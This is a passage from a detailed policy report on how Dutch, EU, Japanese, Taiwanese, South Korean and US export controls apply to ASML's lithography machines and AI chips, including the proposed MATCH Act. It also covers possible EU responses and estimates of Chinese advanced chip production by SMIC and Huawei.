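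The Dutch rules partly cover servicing, by controlling items used in repairs. Since September 2023, specially designed parts, software and technology for the controlled machines have required a licence. The government added older models to the controls in September 2024, and the same requirement has applied to them since. An engineer already in China who fits an uncontrolled part, without using restricted software or documents, may well not need a Dutch licence. American rules also cover the engineer's labour. When Dassen asked whether the government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts, Klever replied that a licence requirement did not mean the government would refuse licences.

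A company does not need a licence to send a listed machine from the Netherlands to a fab in Germany or Ireland, because the rules count only shipments out of the EU as exports. But the Dutch government can demand a licence before the machine leaves the Netherlands if the seller knows it will go on to a country outside the EU.

### What the EU can and cannot do

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) contains a common list of goods that need a licence to leave the EU, which all 27 member states must apply. But each government decides on its own exporters' applications, and the European Commission cannot grant or refuse a licence for ASML. Member states kept this power because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Klever told Dassen that the Commission's role was to help governments coordinate.

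Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to control goods that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it for immersion machines. Article 10 then allows other member states to require licences for the same goods. In her 2023 letter to parliament, the minister at the time, Liesje Schreinemacher, doubted that many would do so soon, because few countries have such equipment to export and no member state had ever used the provision.

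Governments also have to tell one another when they refuse a licence. If a second member state wants to approve essentially the same sale, it must first consult the government that refused, though it can still approve the sale. The EU could ban exports to China through sanctions, as it has done with many exports to Russia, but every member state would have to agree.

Although these rules grew out of concern about China, the Dutch government has stressed from the start that they are country-neutral, including in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). This matters for restraining AI everywhere because the rules also apply to exports to Taiwan, which is outside the EU. ASML already needs Dutch permission to send its most advanced machines to TSMC's fabs there, and a future minister could refuse it without any new law.

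The Netherlands would find it harder to restrict sales to American customers. An EU-wide general licence lets companies ship most goods on the common list to the United States, Japan and a few other partners without applying each time, and the Netherlands cannot change that licence alone. When it moved its best immersion machines to the EU list, it gained the support of 26 other governments for controlling them but lost some of its freedom to restrict sales to an ally. It would also need a security reason to refuse an export. The official explanations of the Dutch rules refer to advanced weapons, and a government worried about AI in general would have to argue that this worry was also a matter of public security.

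### Why the international list stopped growing

For decades, the EU took most of its control list entries for this kind of equipment from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States belong to it, but China and Taiwan do not. Its decisions are not legally binding, so each member has to write them into its own law.

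Members, including Russia, adopt new entries only by consensus. In 2023, Schreinemacher warned that Russia could block the Dutch proposal to list immersion machines, and she thought agreement was unlikely. In November 2024, her successor said consensus was still hard to reach because of the worsening international situation.

Like-minded governments began putting similar goods on their national lists instead. In October 2024 the Netherlands published a second list, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), which included equipment for 3D-printing metal parts. In *Nationale Veiligheid*, Klever (2024) told parliament that other countries had announced or introduced similar measures, and that the Dutch list would therefore help keep competition fair.

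In September 2025 the Commission adopted an update to the common list that added everything on the second Dutch list and part of the chipmaking list. The changes applied from 15 November. Only two of the new entries covered goods that the Netherlands did not already control. The EU could therefore add entries without waiting for Russia's consent, but it took more than two years to adopt the first Dutch limit on immersion machines. The later limit and most of the tools that the Netherlands added in April 2025 are still only on the Dutch list.

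### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool in July 2023, a few weeks before the first Dutch rule took effect. Like the Dutch rule, the Japanese one does not name China, but exporters need individual permission to ship these tools there, while they can use simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories.

The Japanese list covers more production steps than the Dutch one did in 2023, including etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection as well as lithography and deposition. Each country mainly controls what its own companies sell, and the Dutch list has no entry for etching machines. In September 2024 Japan added certain electron microscopes used to examine chips, along with know-how for the newest type of transistor.

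Taiwan's controls matter more for finished chips than for chipmaking tools. Taiwan belongs to neither the EU nor Wassenaar, but its government bases its control list on the EU's, so European updates can spread there. In June 2025, it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Chinese chip designers that are not on the list face fewer obstacles under Taiwanese law, although American rules may still stop TSMC from making their chips. Taiwan also treats the know-how for making chips at 14 nm and finer as a core national technology, with criminal penalties for people who pass it to China without permission.

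South Korea, home to the two largest HBM makers, has mainly controlled exports of technical knowledge. Companies must get government approval, or at least notify the government, before they transfer design and production methods for advanced memory abroad. But when the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, South Korea had no matching rule for the memory itself, so the restriction on Chinese companies buying Korean HBM came from American law.

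### Where a refused buyer can turn

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, but a Chinese fab could turn to Japan's Nikon for immersion machines. The Dutch limits on immersion machines therefore work only as long as Japan is about as strict, and no rule requires it to be. Wassenaar members tell one another about some of the export licences they refuse, but one member's refusal does not bind the others. Japan and the Netherlands also have no duty to consult each other, as EU governments do.

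American, Japanese, European and South Korean companies compete in deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, so losing one supplier matters less to buyers than it does in lithography. Some of the tools that the Netherlands listed in 2025 are not on the common EU list, so a company in another member state could sell an equivalent without a licence unless its government had imposed a similar control.

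Even when the United States and the Netherlands list the same machine, they may reach opposite decisions on the same application, because the US presumes denial while the Dutch judge case by case. The MATCH Act would require allies to adopt the American approach for all of China. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma warned MPs in November 2026 that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

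## How US law reaches tools made abroad, and how Europe can answer

ASML assembles its lithography machines in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. Shipping one to China may require a Dutch licence and sometimes an American one as well, even if the machine never passes through the United States. The US Export Administration Regulations cover everything in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule determine which foreign-made goods are covered. A separate rule applies to Americans, whatever equipment they work on.

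### How Washington claims a machine built in Veldhoven

Under the de minimis rule, American law normally applies to a foreign-made product if more than 25% of its price comes from American parts and software that would need a licence to go to China on their own. A $60 million scanner containing $9 million of such parts has a share of 15%, so the rule does not bring it under American law. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the act, says the EUV machine bound for China during Trump's first term fell below the threshold. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale.

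In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut the American-content threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, if the buyer would use them to make logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer. A single controlled American part was then enough to bring such a machine under US law. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

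The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers foreign goods that come directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. The first Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to advanced chipmaking tools bound for China, including tools that contain a chip from such a factory. Suppose Lam Research sells an etching machine to TSMC, TSMC uses it to make a controller chip, and ASML installs the chip in a scanner. The rule can now cover the scanner even if it has no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule could cover almost any modern machine with electronics.

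Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help advanced Chinese fabs, even with wholly foreign equipment. A year later the Commerce Department exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in friendly countries, including the Netherlands, but did not exempt American companies themselves. An American engineer on ASML's Dutch payroll can therefore do work for which ASML's subsidiary in San Diego would need a licence.

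The December 2024 tool rule also exempts companies from its licence requirement when they ship from any of 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because Washington expects those governments to control the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not on the list. The United States has therefore chosen not to apply the rule to ASML, though it is broad enough to cover the company's best machines.

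### The NXT:1980i before and after September 2024

The NXT:1980i, which the Netherlands began to control in September 2024, shows how the tests fit together.

| Period | Chinese buyer makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer | Chinese buyer makes only older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-November 2023 | No licence from either government | No licence from either government |
| Mid-November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | American licence | No licence from either government |
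| Since 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Under the MATCH Act, if Dutch rules fall short | Dutch and American licences | Dutch and American licences |

At first the machine had too little American content to come under US law through the 25% test, and its overlay was too coarse for the Dutch list. The zero threshold then brought it under US law, but only for buyers that made advanced logic chips. Once the Netherlands listed the machine, the 25% test applied again instead of the zero threshold. Three months later the new FDPR covered the machine, but Dutch exports were exempt, so ASML still needed only a Dutch licence.

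The Dutch listing therefore extended the licence requirement to sales to makers of older chips. Amuse on X cites this as proof that the existing law works, because Washington pressed an ally and the ally aligned its rules. The Dutch did align their list, but they still judge licence applications case by case.

### The rules on finished chips

American jurisdiction over AI chips is much easier to establish. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, and the FDPR covers those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The arguments have mostly been about where to set the threshold.

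In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and almost the same processing power. A year later the department replaced the link-speed test with a score, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and lower limits apply to chips that pack their processing power into a small area.

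Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. The H200 scores about 15,800, or 6.7 times as much.

Policy on both chips has since changed several times:

- In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all.
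- In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue.
- In December 2025 Trump allowed H200 sales in return for 25%.
- In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth. That admits the H200 but not Blackwell, the generation after it.

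Permission to sell H200s to China has not led to large sales. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress is considering together with the MATCH Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the act would for now mostly turn his policy into law. It would mainly stop him from trading the chips away in a negotiation, as he did with the H200. It also covers renting chips in overseas data centres, and a companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking.

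In January 2025, the Biden administration also issued a rule that would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world and capped the computing power that many countries could import. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The same legal tools could support a worldwide restriction on AI chips, but only if the US government chose to impose one.

### What the MATCH Act would do

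Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April, and the Senate version (U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 13 April. Under both bills, American officials would list the tools and fabs that need control and start negotiating with allies immediately.

The tools in question are those that no country of concern makes in sufficient numbers and at comparable quality. Under the Senate bill, quality is comparable if a chipmaker outside those countries would be equally willing to use the Chinese tool or the market leader's, and numbers are sufficient if they would meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern. The bill also covers every immersion DUV machine and several kinds of etching and deposition tool, regardless of what officials decide under that test. Components count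 as well, and UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США* reports that the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf could therefore fall under the new rules alongside ASML.

The Senate bill sets stricter rules for five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. For their fabs, it restricts any item that American law can reach, not just chokepoint tools. It applies the same restriction to Chinese toolmakers, which would cut them off from foreign parts.

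The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) softened the House bill, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to Amuse on X. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His amendment differs from the Senate bill in ways that matter to ASML.

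| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text for the defence bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days after enactment |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Named companies | Five, with all their fabs | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by cross-reference, where US rules already restrict them |
| Licences to export chokepoint tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
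| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, no explicit policy of denial |
| What triggers American controls | Officials certify that diplomacy with an ally has failed and that delay would harm national security | Officials do not certify that every supplier ally has complied |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The House text would still cover Huawei and Hua Hong, because it also applies to any Chinese-owned fab in China that makes advanced chips. But their fabs for older chips would face fewer restrictions. Both versions exempt existing fabs in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix.

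If Trump signed the defence bill on 24 December 2026, the Senate deadline would fall on 23 May 2027 and the House deadline on 21 August. The full extension would move the Senate deadline to 21 August.

The bills give the Commerce Department several ways to extend American controls to an ally's exports. It could remove the exemption that now protects Dutch and Japanese exporters. It could also restrict what foreign companies do with American components. For instance, it could let Cymer ship light sources to ASML in Veldhoven only if ASML keeps them out of machines for China, without claiming jurisdiction over the finished machines. The House text would also require officials to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, explaining their obligations and the penalties. The law it cites allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

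An ally can avoid all this by adopting controls with "the same practical effect." The Netherlands could keep its own law and licensing office, as long as it refused the sales that the US would refuse. If the ally later relaxed its controls, American officials would have 60 days to reimpose US controls. Under the House text, a change in licensing practice can count as relaxing controls.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

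The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-July, lawmakers were moving to add the MATCH Act and the two chip bills to it (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Eastland reports that his was the last agreement the bills needed and that they had changed only minimally.

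Under one change, toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. This is close to what the House had already proposed, and how much it helps ASML depends on how officials decide licence applications. The House text requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard." Because the preceding line concerns exports and a presumption of denial, a strict administration might apply that presumption to servicing as well.

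The Dutch government did not accept the concession. On 4 December, Sjoerdsma said that the Dutch position had not changed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

On that date the MATCH Act was still not law, and Congress had yet to pass the combined defence package. Press accounts differed on the deadline for allies. UA.News reported 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported eight months, which could be either the House deadline or the Senate deadline with its extension. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the odds of enactment were good. Trump could veto the package, but Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

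### Asking Washington not to enforce it

The Dutch government would prefer to stop the bill. Prime minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with American leaders at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*). If it passes, the government hopes the Trump administration will not apply it. Sjoerdsma said after a meeting of EU trade ministers that the administration could choose not to (tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined that meeting by video and agreed to keep talking, but stressed that the proposal came from Congress (UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*).

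Trump has ignored deadlines of this kind before. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, but his administration declined to enforce the law for about a year while it arranged a sale. Amuse on X notes that he has also bargained with export rules, agreeing in 2025 to suspend for a year a rule that extended restrictions to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies.

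The administration's discretion would depend on which version Congress passes. Under the House version, American controls take effect unless officials certify that every allied supplier country has complied, and officials may not use the extension to accept weaker rules. Under the Senate version, controls take effect only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm national security. An administration that kept negotiating could therefore say that diplomacy had not failed yet. The Senate bill also sets a deadline for deciding, but missing it would not by itself subject ASML to American controls.

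The administration's timing also matters, because a delay in writing the new regulations would help ASML far more than lenient enforcement afterwards. If the Commerce Department never issues the regulations, ASML has no new American rule to break. If it issues them but promises not to enforce them, ASML would ship at its own risk, because a later administration could prosecute, and companies usually want more than a promise before they take such a risk.

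### The Blocking Statute

If Washington does apply the act, the EU could use its Blocking Statute to forbid European companies to obey it. A trade expert suggested this to Reuters as a possible response, according to CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026). The EU adopted the statute in November 1996 to counter American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran. It bars European companies from complying with the foreign laws on its list, bars European courts from recognising foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

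The statute had its main test in 2018, when Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. The EU added the sanctions to the statute's list, but large European companies, including Total, Siemens and Maersk, withdrew from Iran or wound down their business there anyway. EU exports to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019. The companies judged that losing access to American customers and banks would hurt them more than breaking a European rule. The rule was also hard to enforce, because a company could say that it had left for commercial reasons, and Iran was an unattractive enough market to make this plausible.

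In 2021 the EU's highest court made that excuse somewhat harder to use. Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, had sued Telekom Deutschland for cancelling its phone and internet contracts. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise. It also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. ASML could argue that it would, since it depends on American suppliers.

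China is a much better market for ASML than Iran was for most European companies, so ASML would have more reason to stay. But the statute would not protect it from losing parts. If the US government barred Cymer from exporting light sources from California, no European court could order the shipment. The Commission would also have to add the MATCH Act to the statute's list, which so far covers sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

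### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU can also act against the foreign government itself under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. The instrument applies when a country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit that definition closely, since it sets a deadline for the Netherlands to change its export rules or face American controls.

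The Commission first has about four months to investigate. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. This requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must then try to negotiate, and if this fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, normally within another six months. It could raise tariffs, shut American companies out of public contracts, or restrict trade in services and intellectual property rights. If every stage took its full time, the EU would need about a year, longer than either version of the MATCH Act gives US allies. But a threat of coercion is enough to start the procedure, so the Commission could begin as soon as Congress passed the bill.

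The majority is harder to count on. France and Ireland spoke up for the Netherlands at the trade ministers' meeting, UA.News reports, but Poland's deputy economy minister urged the EU and the United States to work together on China instead of threatening each other. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, told Bloomberg that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively," according to Global Times. The EU and the United States were also still implementing their 2025 trade agreement when the dispute arose. In January 2026, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, European leaders discussed the instrument, and he withdrew the threat before they used it.

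Countermeasures could penalise the United States for keeping its controls on ASML but would not lift them, so they are most useful as a threat. They could include limits on the EU's own exports, even of goods already on its control list. If enough member states agree, the EU could therefore use the instrument to restrict exports to the United States that its EU-wide general licence allows, but only in response to coercion, not to slow down AI.

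### Removing American parts

ASML could also try to build machines that American law does not reach. Using fewer controlled American parts would have helped under the old 25% test, and removing all of them would have helped even under the zero threshold. The MATCH Act leaves almost no room for this. All the published versions cover foreign products with any controlled American content. They also cover products that contain a chip "presumptively designed or produced, directly or indirectly" with American technology, software or equipment.

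A lithography machine contains many chips. ASML would have to replace each one with a chip designed without Synopsys or Cadence software and made without American tools, and then prove it, since the bill presumes otherwise. No supplier offers the full range of such chips that the machine needs. The most likely future source is China, which is trying to build production lines without American equipment.

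Replacing only the most important American components would be easier, at least for immersion machines. Japan's Gigaphoton makes lasers that compete with Cymer's. A scanner with a Japanese laser would still fall under the MATCH Act, but Washington could no longer stop ASML from building it by withholding the light source. It would have to punish ASML after the sale, through its American subsidiaries and by restricting its access to other American parts. This substitution wouldn't work for EUV machines, because only Cymer makes their light source.

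## How much advanced chip production the controls have prevented in China

Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, yet they mass-produce AI processors and the chips in Huawei's best phones. The controls have therefore limited advanced production without stopping it. How much production they have prevented depends on what SMIC can print with immersion machines, how many of the resulting chips work, and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese companies can get for their AI processors.

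### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, is the third generation of its 7 nm technology. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, describe how the research firm SemiAnalysis cut open a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and measured its wiring and transistors under an electron microscope. The paper gives N+3 a calculated density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, a process several generations old.

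Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that SMIC intends its N+3 process to perform like a 5 nm process, but TechInsights' teardown, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, found its features significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The gap in energy use is even larger. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power processor core outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while using less than a quarter of the electricity, although some of that advantage comes from Apple's design.

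The teardown also shows how heavily SMIC relies on multi-patterning with its immersion machines. The finest wiring layer repeats every 32.5 nm, too fine even for double patterning. SMIC appears to use the film-and-etch version of multi-patterning twice in a row, turning each printed line into four. The next two layers need one round of this. TSMC's N6 needs no quadruple patterning in the layers the teardown compared.

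Experts disagree about whether SMIC can make denser chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese fabs "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner outline two possible further generations, at about 138 and 164 million transistors per square millimetre, the first of which would match TSMC's 5 nm process. They think each change is plausible on its own, but more layers would need quadruple patterning and the costs would add up. Even the second generation would be less dense than the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips. The research institute Epoch AI puts that process at about 224 million and expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density through 2030.

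### How many advanced wafers

Two people briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia early in 2026 that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, estimated much higher capacity at SMIC alone, with 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called this estimate conservative. Part of the difference may be that Nikkei's sources were describing output and SemiAnalysis was estimating capacity, since a new production line can take many months to reach full output.

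On either figure, advanced chips take up a small share of SMIC's capacity. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a total capacity of 1.1 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, counted in the older 8-inch size. Advanced chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 4% of the total and 60,000 about 12%.

China wants to produce 100,000 advanced wafers a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Nikkei Asia's sources doubted that fabs could expand so fast without better access to foreign tools. But Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has joined SMIC in making 7 nm chips and expects to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*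 reports, citing Reuters. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC licensed its process to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

Demand for advanced chip production in China is well ahead of supply. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. However, the 93.7% figure includes the older chips that make up most of SMIC's output.

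### What low yields cost

Unnamed industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the yield from making advanced chips with older lithography tools at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% for SMIC's 7 nm process and 90% for TSMC's. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't check the 40% or below-50% figures.

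A single yield figure for SMIC also means little, because yield falls steeply as chips get larger. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. The same formula gives about 18% for the dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the smaller dies in its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also considers whether small dies and advanced packaging could give China reasonable yields.

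A wafer with room for 60 large chips produces 48 working chips at 80% yield, but only 24 at 40%. A hypothetical example assumes that a lithography machine makes 6,000 exposures a day, each wafer normally needs 30 of them, and a finished wafer costs $10,000. It also assumes that one layer now needs four exposures instead of one, and that each additional exposure, with its etching, costs $100 and ruins 2% of the chips that would otherwise have worked.

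| Case | Working chips per wafer | Wafers per machine per day | Working chips per machine per day | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% yield, one exposure per layer | 48 | 200 | 9,600 | $208 |
| 40% yield, one exposure per layer | 24 | 200 | 4,800 | $417 |
| 40% yield, one layer with four exposures | 22.6 | 182 | 4,100 | $456 |

One difficult layer reduces the machine's output by a further 14%. Five such layers would reduce it to about 2,400 working chips a day, a quarter of the first case, and raise the cost of each chip to about $650. (The insiders' 40% presumably already includes the losses from multi-patterning, so it would be wrong to subtract them again from SMIC's real output. SMIC's film-and-etch method also needs fewer exposures than this example, but more deposition and etching.)

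The extra cost matters less than the lost capacity. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's better version of the Ascend 950, so Huawei could absorb a few hundred dollars more per die, and the Chinese government subsidises the industry. But a fab that can't buy more of the best machines can't easily replace the chips it loses.

### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, calculates how many chips that memory could supply, and multiplies that number by each chip's processing power. It gives the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

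| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from earlier stockpiling and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million Huawei chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each on average about a seventh as powerful, so their total compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is 6%.

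The memory shortage has changed Huawei's designs. The 950PR has no HBM and is specialised for processing the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

Some of the inputs are uncertain. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. So does the total of 1.5 million that Epoch AI cites as agreeing with its own, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches its estimated HBM capacity only at the end of each year and that a finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, the estimate of Huawei's production would rise by about 720,000 chips, but Huawei's compute would still be only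 about 5% of Nvidia's.

The estimate may also be too high. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM need nearly a million stacks of it, but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM and doesn't disclose who makes it.

Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes Huawei gets about two-thirds to three-quarters of that HBM. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get in China, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11% as much as Nvidia.

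Over those two years, the gap comes to depend less on memory and more on compute per gigabyte, so extra HBM would help Huawei less each year. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have from Chinese makers, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, because TSMC's better processes and packaging let Nvidia put far more processing power beside the same memory.

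Huawei's 2028 output is a larger share of Nvidia's, 3.2%, when measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed. Memory speed may be the fairer measure for generating text, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Neither measure accounts for Huawei's weaker software, which lowers the performance its customers get.

### After 2030

Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the 5–7 nm level until at least the end of the decade. Huawei's main hope of getting past that limit is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processing circuits instead of shrinking the circuits. Huawei aims for the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, and its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

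Huawei has shown that LogicFolding works on a phone. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* gives the company's figure of 53.5% more transistors in the same area. AI chips are much harder to make this way because they are larger and both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with only about 1% of two-layer 800-square-millimetre chips. AI chips also produce far more heat.

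Existing controls do little to stop Huawei from trying to bond two chip layers together. Most of the machines that align and bond the layers need no special licence, including those made by Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of these machines. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The controlled tools matter more for raising yields and for adding a third layer, which Huawei may need to reach its 2031 target.

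### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | Huawei AI chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were unlimited | About 1.2 million | Over 5 million | Not given |

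McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the number of chips from public estimates, doubled it for his aggressive case, and multiplied by the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps. He did not model the supply chain. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire's aggressive figure of 800,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate and the one Epoch AI now uses, so his median case was probably too low. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so large that doubling Huawei's adds only a couple of percentage points.

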